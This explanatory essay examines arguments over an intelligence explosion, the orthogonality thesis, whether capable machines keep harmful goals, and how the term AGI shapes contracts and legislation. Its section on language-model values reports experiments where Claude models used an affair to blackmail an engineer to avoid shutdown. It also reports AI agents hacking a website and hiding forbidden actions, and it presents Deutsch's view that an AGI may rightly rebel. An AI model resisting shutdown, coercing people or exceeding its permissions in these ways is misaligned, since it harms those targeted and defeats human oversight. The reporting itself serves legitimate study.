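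This argument uses "intelligent" to mean both having great mental ability in general and being good at designing machines, and someone could easily be brilliant at most things but hopeless at designing AI. Chalmers accepts that his premises assume a measure of intelligence that applies to any system, but he thinks the argument can do without one. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) explains how. All he needs is a capacity that helps to create more of itself and that goes along with other capacities we care about. Skill at designing AI systems is an obvious candidate, and it gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence:

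1. People will build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI systems.
2. That machine will design a much better designer, which will do the same, and so on many times.
3. Machines that are extremely good at designing AI systems will also be extremely good at other things that matter, such as science, persuasion or war.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless we can put it on a scale. That is a problem for the original argument but not for this one, which needs only a way to compare designers. *Rebooting the singularity* defends the idea of an intelligence explosion against recent philosophical critics. It also describes the explosion without using the word "intelligence", as a period of rapid technological progress that begins once AI systems can contribute to AI research.

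The argument now depends on the third premise, as it depended before on the word "intelligence". That premise is most plausible in Epoch AI's deep world, where a machine that became better at one thing would become better at the rest. In a contingent world, a machine that was superb at designing AI systems might be a poor negotiator, but it could presumably design a system that negotiated well if it had enough examples of negotiations for training.

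### Do the returns diminish too fast?

The second premise could fail if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, as Chalmers recognised. If a 10% improvement in one generation of machines led to a 5% improvement in the next, then 2.5% and so on, the machines would never get more than about 21% better than they were at the start. If every generation improved by 10%, they would be a thousand times better after 73 generations.

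Thorstad thinks returns will probably diminish. He is willing to grant that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to ours, but not that it will keep growing at an accelerating rate, as it does in one of Bostrom's models. There, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen.

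Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, though, because better machines also do research faster. Suppose the first doubling of a machine's ability takes a year, and each doubling lets it do research twice as fast. What happens next depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before:

| Research each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Time each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
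|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | A quarter less than the one before | 3.8 years |
| Twice as much | One year | 10 years |
| Three times as much | Half as long again as the one before | 113 years |

Returns diminish in all three cases, but progress accelerates only in the first.

In Thorstad's own example of computer chips, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. There were 21 or 22 doublings in that time, so each took only about 14% more research than the one before. If machines had been doing the research, and each doubling had made them more than 14% faster at it, progress would have sped up. They might not have become that much faster, since chip research also depends on factories and experiments. Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts an explosion should provide evidence on this point, but his figures don't show that an explosion won't happen.

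Recent progress doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single index of capability. According to Globaia, the top score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. This rise doesn't rule out diminishing returns. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, so a rise from 160 to 170 may not represent as much improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. Companies also spent far more on computing power over those years, so each point may have cost more than the last.

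Kelly argued in 2017 that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially but its performance was not. He had no scale for performance either. We would learn more by measuring how much research each new improvement takes, and how much faster the improved system can do that research. This speedup will depend largely on how much of the research is waiting for experiments.

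## Can a generally intelligent machine keep a fixed, harmful goal?

A machine could be far better than people at science, persuasion and war and still do no harm if its goals were harmless. An argument that superintelligence would be dangerous therefore needs a premise about goals as well as one about ability. Critics have objected that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, and that a machine clever enough to threaten us would also be clever enough to reconsider a harmful goal and give it up.

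### The orthogonality thesis

The usual premise about goals is the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. A highly intelligent AI could have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on a particular island, or making as many paperclips as possible. The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to become unintelligent might soon lose its intelligence.

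Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which makes the thesis easier to defend. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be very good at planning, for example at scheduling all his painful appointments for Tuesdays. Bostrom also allows that there may be moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand and act on, but a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever else it takes to understand them.

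The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the claim about possibility and then use it as if it showed that hostile AI was likely. The objection is fair, and the thesis alone can't establish that AI would be dangerous.

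Bostrom adds that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same instrumental ones, such as staying in operation. They would also have a reason to keep their final goals. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will probably make more of them if it still has that goal next year.

### Two senses of "intelligence" in one argument

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument for the danger and accuse it of equivocation. With the two senses of "intelligence" marked, it goes like this:

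1. Superintelligent AI (in the general sense) is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence (in the instrumental sense) can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI (in both senses) poses an existential risk for humanity.

The claim that machines will surpass us is about general intelligence, which means human mental abilities but more of them, including the ability to reflect on goals and ethics. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goals an agent already has. Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true on these readings, but that the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Even if general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, the thesis covers only part of what a superintelligent machine could do, and its other abilities might lead it to give up a harmful goal.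 *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's 2014 book and counts three meanings of "intelligence" in it.

The obvious fix is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, so Müller and Cannon try each in turn. If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the orthogonality thesis implies that a machine could do all the thinking people do and still have any goal. But people revise their goals. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could reflect on this and decide to care about something else, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a far more capable machine couldn't do the same.

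If "intelligence" is instrumental in both premises, the problem is the claim about losing control. AlphaZero is far better than people at board games, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about the world beyond the board. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a more worrying chess machine, which works out that it would win more games if it had more electricity and nobody could turn it off. Müller and Cannon answer that this machine is reasoning about the world outside the game, which takes general intelligence. They think it would be arbitrary to assume that a machine that can do this can't also ask whether winning at chess is worth killing people for.

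Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep deciding which goals matter as the battle changes, and may give up a battle to win the war. But this example works against their argument. A general who retreats has changed an instrumental goal for the sake of a final one, winning the war. She takes a much wider view than the soldier, yet she could be brilliant without ever asking whether the war was worth winning. Similarly, a machine could consider everything in the world as a possible means to its goal and never question the goal.

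### Reflecting on a goal and keeping it

A machine might also question its goal and keep it. Häggström (2021) makes this his main reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He considers four ways a superintelligent machine could fail to act on better goals. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or be able to but never do so. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones.

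Häggström argues that a superintelligent machine would be able to reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do any kind of thinking that we can. He also argues that it could not revise a goal without acting on the revision, because in AI research a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He expects that it would sometimes reflect on its final goals, but considers how often an open question. His case therefore depends on whether reflecting on those goals would lead the machine to revise them.

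Suppose a paperclip machine considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. If it expects to make a billion paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will keep its goal, and it will have made no mistake in its reasoning. It would switch only if switching led to more paperclips. Häggström imagines a case in which a stronger AI that can read the machine's code orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the machine obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine adopts the new goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

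Müller and Cannon list thoughts that a superhuman Go program supposedly couldn't have, such as the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. For example, a more intelligent mind can still consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely to conclude that this is true. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, killing everyone doesn't have negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, so an intelligent program would reject the claim. If the phrase means more suffering, the program could accept the claim and not care.

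The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that some goals are better than others by a deeper standard. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had always been to make paperclips until something worthier came along, not to maximise them. He admits that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes part of what he is defending, that a machine can have a stable final goal.

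Häggström's reply is also limited because the machine in his thought experiment has only one goal. When people change their goals after reflection, they usually do so because of something else they care about. A man obsessed with his career may change after noticing how rarely he sees his children, because he already loves them. The machine has no other goal that could prompt such a change. Häggström's closest human example is a heroin addict who robs his mother, but many addicts wish they didn't want heroin, and some manage to stop. A machine with several vague and conflicting goals might also change a great deal as it thought about them. So Häggström has shown that a highly capable machine could keep a harmful goal without being stupid, but not that most capable machines would be so single-minded.

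### Would moral facts save us?

Häggström accepts that his argument could fail if some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, a view called moral realism. For it to fail, any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and knowing it would have to make the agent act on it.

*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* puts the probability of moral realism at about 85% and grants that the case against orthogonality depends on it. Suppose we accept that figure and assume a 70% chance that intelligent agents could discover the moral facts if there are any, and a 50% chance that agents who discovered them would have to act on them. The probability of all three is then only about 30%.

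Even then, we would be safe only if morality favoured keeping us alive. If the right thing to do is to produce as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might rearrange our atoms into something that feels more pleasure than we do. Häggström notes that Bostrom considered this possibility and suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the other galaxies would be used to produce pleasure.

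### The argument without the word "intelligence"

The argument for danger doesn't need the disputed word. We can state it like this:

1. People may build machines that are much better than they are at predicting and planning in the wider world, and may be unable to control them.
2. Being that good at predicting and planning doesn't guarantee harmless goals.
3. Therefore, such machines might do enormous harm and could even kill everyone.

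This version of the argument relies on one kind of ability throughout, so it contains no equivocation. Müller and Cannon could still object that no machine could plan so widely without reflecting on its goals. But after Häggström's reply, they would also have to show that reflection leads to harmless goals, and they haven't. They accept that very capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, but they deny that this would be due to superintelligence.

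The conclusion is only that such machines might do enormous harm. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible, but the probability of harm depends on which goals our methods of building machines actually produce. Häggström credits Armstrong with also suggesting that reflection might lead machines towards one of a limited number of stable goals, as rain flows into one of several lakes depending on where it falls. Researchers would then need to find out which of these goals were good for us and start each machine where it would reach a good one.

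### An AGI as a person

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch rejects the idea of an AGI with a fixed goal because he thinks goals are like any other ideas, which a thinking being invents, criticises and improves. He believes an AGI could understand anything we can, so he counts it as a person and thinks it should have full human rights. In his view, building an AGI that couldn't help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child to be unable to choose a path in life, and the AGI would be entitled to rebel.

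Deutsch compares creating an AGI to bringing up a child. Worries about rogue AGIs remind him of older people's worries that the young will reject their culture's values. He sees no reason to expect that AGIs will generally become enemies of an open society, one that allows criticism and change, if they grow up as full members of it. He accepts that some will become criminals and that AGIs could therefore be very dangerous, but he thinks they would be dangerous "exactly as humans are".

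Part of Deutsch's disagreement with Häggström is about words. Both could accept that a machine with an unchangeable goal wouldn't revise it, and that a machine able to judge its goals by other standards isn't a pure paperclip maximiser. Deutsch wouldn't call the first machine an AGI. They would still disagree about whether it could plan well enough to be dangerous.

Deutsch thinks a generally intelligent machine could not keep a fixed, harmful goal, because the more someone restricts a mind's creativity to a single direction, the worse the mind becomes at dealing with unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is the long stagnation of prehistory, which he blames on early societies that trained their children to be psychologically unable to depart from tradition. But on his account these societies suppressed new ideas about everything, including better ways of getting what people already wanted.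 By contrast, a machine with the fixed goal of making paperclips would have good reason to adopt a new way of making steel. Claude's theorem about the Riemann zeta function is a small piece of evidence that creativity can serve a given goal, because Claude found unexpected mathematics while working on a problem that somebody else had set.

### Does being able to revise values lead to good ones?

Deutsch's own account of history is a strong reason to doubt that a mind able to revise its values will improve them. He thinks that prehistoric people eventually had the same mental potential as we do, but were "monstrously inhuman in the actual content of their thoughts". He also mentions the slave owners and heretic burners of later centuries. All of these people could in principle have revised their values, but for a very long time hardly any of them changed them for the better.

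Deutsch can answer that their cultures prevented them from criticising the values they had inherited, and that values have improved where people are free to criticise them. This has some support, since open societies did abolish slavery. But his answer makes good values depend on a particular kind of upbringing, and an AGI might not respond to that upbringing as a child does. Children are born with a capacity for affection and depend on other people for years. As Bostrom points out, an artificial mind needn't care about cooperation or reputation.

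Understanding people isn't the same as caring about them. A good con artist, for example, understands his victims and cheats them anyway. So even if a being that can understand anything can understand why cruelty is wrong, as Deutsch might say, it could still be cruel. Häggström identified this gap between knowing the moral truth and acting on it. Deutsch also argues that nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think, without running it. If so, nobody can prove in advance that it won't reason its way to terrible values.

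Deutsch's comparison with people also leaves out that machines can be copied. He replies to one version of this worry by pointing out that an AGI would have to share its hardware and other possessions with any copy it made, and that courts could fine a criminal AGI. Those facts would constrain an AGI that lives under the law, but they don't remove the problem. Suppose that one in 10,000 well-raised people becomes an enemy of civilisation. If the same is true of AGIs, a million that grew up separately would include about 100 enemies, and the rest could help to stop them. Now suppose that all million are copies of a single AGI and keep its values. The average number of enemies is still 100, but there is now a one in 10,000 chance that all million are enemies, in which case nobody may be able to stop them.

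### Powerful machines that aren't people

Deutsch's argument is even less reassuring about machines that aren't AGIs in his sense. He says computer programs to date have no idea what they are doing or why. A program like that can't learn morality as a child does, but it might still be able to shut down a country's electricity. Deutsch warns about weapons in the hands of civilisation's enemies, and such a program could be one of those weapons. But his argument doesn't deal with a program that does harm its owners never intended.

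The orthogonality thesis is most plausible for machines of this kind, because nobody expects them to reflect on their goals and improve them. So someone could agree with everything Deutsch says about AGIs and still accept the argument for danger. His moral objection to controlling AGIs doesn't apply to these machines either, because he thinks restricting a present-day AI's thoughts does it no harm. The same restrictions would be sensible precautions with a program but would enslave a person, so a mistake about which one we had built could be serious either way.

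### What do language models learn about values?

Language models learn from human writing, which contains a lot of moral argument and many villains, rather than starting with a single goal like the paperclip machine or growing up like children. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how older Claude models behaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI with the goal of serving American interests learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one example, a model raised the moral concern that using the affair could be considered blackmail but chose to use it anyway, reasoning that being shut down would end its ability to serve its goal.

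Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. On a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. So the model had learned some good values, but whether it acted on them depended partly on what the AI in the scenario was called.

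Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced it to about 1% and also improved the model's results on a broader set of tests. In another experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Reasons seem to carry over to new situations better than examples do, which fits Deutsch's view that moral education requires understanding. But Anthropic chose the values, and a 19% blackmail rate is still high.

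Other training carried over poorly to new situations. After training on dilemmas like those in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such dilemmas. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey adds that Anthropic increasingly needs to look inside its models to anticipate how training will affect their alignment.

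evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, is more positive about the models of the time. Asked to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average person would, evhub thought it would be close and would probably pick Claude. But evhub was still very worried about future models. A model doesn't need a fixed, harmful goal to be dangerous. It could have decent values in almost every situation and still do great harm in one that its training didn't cover.

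## How do these words affect public debate, contracts and law?

The words used for a machine can affect what people think of it, and AI researchers have warned each other about this for fifty years. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL before showing that those parts understood anything or had goals. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and advised programmers to call such a part G0034, then see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 does some of what understanding involves. He also thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused a lot of needless excitement, and suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

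This is much like Chalmers's method of elimination, applied to computer code. But an unflattering name can beg the question too. Neither a programmer who types UNDERSTAND nor someone who calls a language model "autocomplete" has shown whether the software understands.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described a different problem in *The Emotion Machine* (2006). He called words like "consciousness" "suitcase words" because people pack many different mental processes into them. If "understanding" is a suitcase word, McDermott's programmer has to choose which process to look for before he can check whether G0034 understands. The term "AGI" has both problems, because it has several definitions and a company can apply it to a product before showing that the product meets any of them.

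In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) varied the term for automated decision-making systems in two studies, with 397 and 622 participants. The term affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. So a poll that asks whether "AI" should screen job applicants may get different answers from one that asks about "a computer program", even if public opinion hasn't changed. The effect could be smaller for products that people use every day, since they can judge those from experience as well as by name. It may be larger for superintelligent machines, which nobody has used, although Langer and colleagues didn't test that.

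### Is AGI a bad goal for research?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that talk of AGI makes six "traps" worse. The most obvious is the illusion of consensus. Two laboratories can both say they are working towards AGI when one wants to automate office work and the other wants a machine that learns like a child. In a related trap, "generality debt", researchers promise a general system and put off deciding what it is for. Many papers rely on the word "general" without defining it, though it can mean that a system does many tasks, that someone could train it for any task, or that it copes with data unlike any it has seen.

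A vague goal also encourages bad science, because it is hard to say what would count as failure. One example is the claim that a model showed "imagination" because it could link objects to the wider scene in a picture, which is the kind of mistake McDermott described.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to how the field chooses its goals. They think researchers often present a goal as purely technical when it depends on social and ethical values, and they give Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example. In a "goal lottery", people adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than good reasons. For instance, researchers chase the top score on a popular benchmark because it brings money and prestige, even if the benchmark is a poor guide to how a system performs in use. The sixth trap is "normalized exclusion", in which the field gets used to leaving other disciplines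 and communities out of decisions about what AI is for.

They recommend pursuing many specific goals. If the field needs a single goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings", but that is at least as vague as AGI. A company that automates nursing and a union that opposes it could both say they were pursuing it.

Their doubts about benchmarks have some support, since models with high scores on ARC-AGI-3 still fell short on real work at Epoch AI. But companies that say they are aiming at AGI have produced proofs of famous theorems, and they didn't have to agree on what AGI is to make their models better at mathematics. The term therefore seems less harmful when it names a goal than when it describes results, because readers of results need to know what the system can do.

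### Mueller's case against the concept

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further, calling AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". Mueller (2025) argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* that the idea is an illusion that distorts the governance of digital technology. The Internet Governance Project (2024), which he directs, summarised an earlier version of the paper. He thinks people who fear extinction make three connected mistakes: they suppose that a machine could have general intelligence like ours, attribute human motives to machines, and assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have almost unlimited power.

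Mueller wants separate rules for separate uses of AI. Malone gives the examples of doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers dealing with AI and copyright. This approach helps because doctors know what can go wrong with a diagnosis and can check a program's advice against what happens to patients. People can't check a rule about AGI this way until they agree on what AGI is.

People usually reply that arguments for the danger don't need the term AGI, as Hendrycks and colleagues' list of dangerous kinds of AI illustrates. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes an incident in May 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. We can worry about this without believing that the agents had general intelligence, human motives or unlimited power. It is also hard to see which profession should have regulated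 them, because they weren't medical or legal programs.

Mueller could answer that hacking is already illegal and that courts can hold OpenAI responsible for its software, but those remedies come only after the harm. Someone still has to decide how to test a general-purpose model before release, when nobody knows everything people will use it for or what it will do without being asked. Mueller may be right that "AGI" is a poor guide to which rules we need, but the case for testing these models doesn't depend on the word.

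### The AGI clause

For several years, a commercial contract depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it got rights to OpenAI's technology only up to the point where OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public during the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defined AGI almost word for word as OpenAI's charter does, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

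OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2024). So OpenAI could end some of Microsoft's rights under their deal by applying a very vague definition. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

In 2023 the companies agreed on a financial test. According to The Decoder, it added to the earlier definition a requirement that the systems be able to earn OpenAI's early investors their maximum returns, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it isn't a measure of intelligence. A program that could only design drugs might earn $100 billion from one extremely successful drug. If two companies each built a machine that could do any office job, competition might keep prices so low that neither made that much. The test also concerned what the systems were *able* to earn, so the companies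 could still have disagreed about whether OpenAI had met it.

In October 2025, the companies changed the process again so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on the panel's decision. Its access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. A panel deals with the conflict of interest but not with the vagueness of the term "AGI", so experts who disagreed about whether a system had to learn from experience could have voted differently on the same evidence.

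In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition and the process hadn't changed (OpenAI, 2026). They replaced the terms in April. Under the new agreement, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

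| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 | The same, with the ability to earn early investors about $100 billion | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI announced no new definition | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel |
| April 2026 | The published terms don't mention AGI | Nobody |

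Willison (2026) concludes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the clause no longer applies. OpenAI didn't say so directly, but the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" is hard to read any other way. The companies had spent seven years trying to define AGI, or to find someone who could recognise it, and ended up using a cap on payments and dates, such as 2030, that anyone can check.

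The change also affects the consequences of announcing AGI. When Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft apparently stood to lose nothing. If OpenAI's board had formally declared AGI two years earlier, Microsoft could have lost its rights to whatever OpenAI built next.

### How can a law define superintelligence?

Legislators have to describe the systems they want to regulate. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that their choice of terms affects whether anyone can enforce the law. The European Union's AI Act uses the category "general-purpose AI", while the British government chose "frontier AI" for its 2023 safety summit.

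In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed permanently banning superintelligence and creating a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N*). The scope of such a ban depends almost entirely on how it defines superintelligence. For Bostrom, a superintelligence has to be far better than people in virtually every domain. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set a much lower standard in a 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under that bill, a superintelligence need only match people across most tasks, provided that it can also work by itself for long periods and might be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Many researchers would call that an AGI. A company could therefore build a superintelligence under the bill's definition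 and truthfully say that it wasn't building one in Bostrom's sense.

The same bill avoids this difficulty when it defines which systems the government should evaluate. It covers any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a developer can estimate the total in advance. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations, and the bill would cover it. With 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵ and the bill would not cover the model, although the two versions might perform almost identically.

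A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Suppose that every year, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability. After four years, developers could match a model that had taken 10²⁶ operations with one that took about 6 × 10²⁴, which the bill wouldn't cover. Legislators can let a regulator change the number, but someone has to notice that it needs changing. Computing power is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but examiners can't tell from it whether a model is dangerous.

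The main bills of December 2026 leave that question to a regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Each would create a body in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. "Dangerous" is vague too, but a regulator can break it down into specific abilities and test for each one.

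### Surrendering free will

In November 2026 AI leaders argued about "surrendering human free will", a phrase from an Axios headline that is even harder to define. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) wrote that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many other cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

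Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

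The phrase "free will" made the dispute harder to follow. A passenger who lets a machine drive can still choose, and philosophical debates about free will are mostly not about who steers. Without the phrase, we can ask who sets the machine's aims, who can overrule it, and whether those people understand enough to know when they should. The rivals hardly seem to disagree about who should govern. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Amodei also complained that competitors talk about "human control" and AI being "just a tool" while building much the same products as everyone else. His complaint is fair, because a company can call its product a tool however many decisions the product makes.

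His distinction works well for the car, because the passenger still chooses the destination. It works less well for some of his earlier examples. In a 2024 essay he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He suggested that the systems might derive their judgements from human values, but deciding who gets what across a whole economy is a large part of governing. He has also said democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies use them first. A weapon that selects and attacks a target completes a task, but it also exercises one of a government's most serious powers.

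Small tasks can also add up to government. Suppose a state lets an AI handle every claim for disability benefits from start to finish. Deciding one claim is a task, much like designing a drug, but after a million claims the AI may have settled who gets support without anyone voting for that policy. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, even if no machine ever formally takes power. Officials would still be governing if they could see that the AI was rejecting too many people with back pain and could change how it judged them. Otherwise, the AI would be making the policy, even if the law still put officials in charge.
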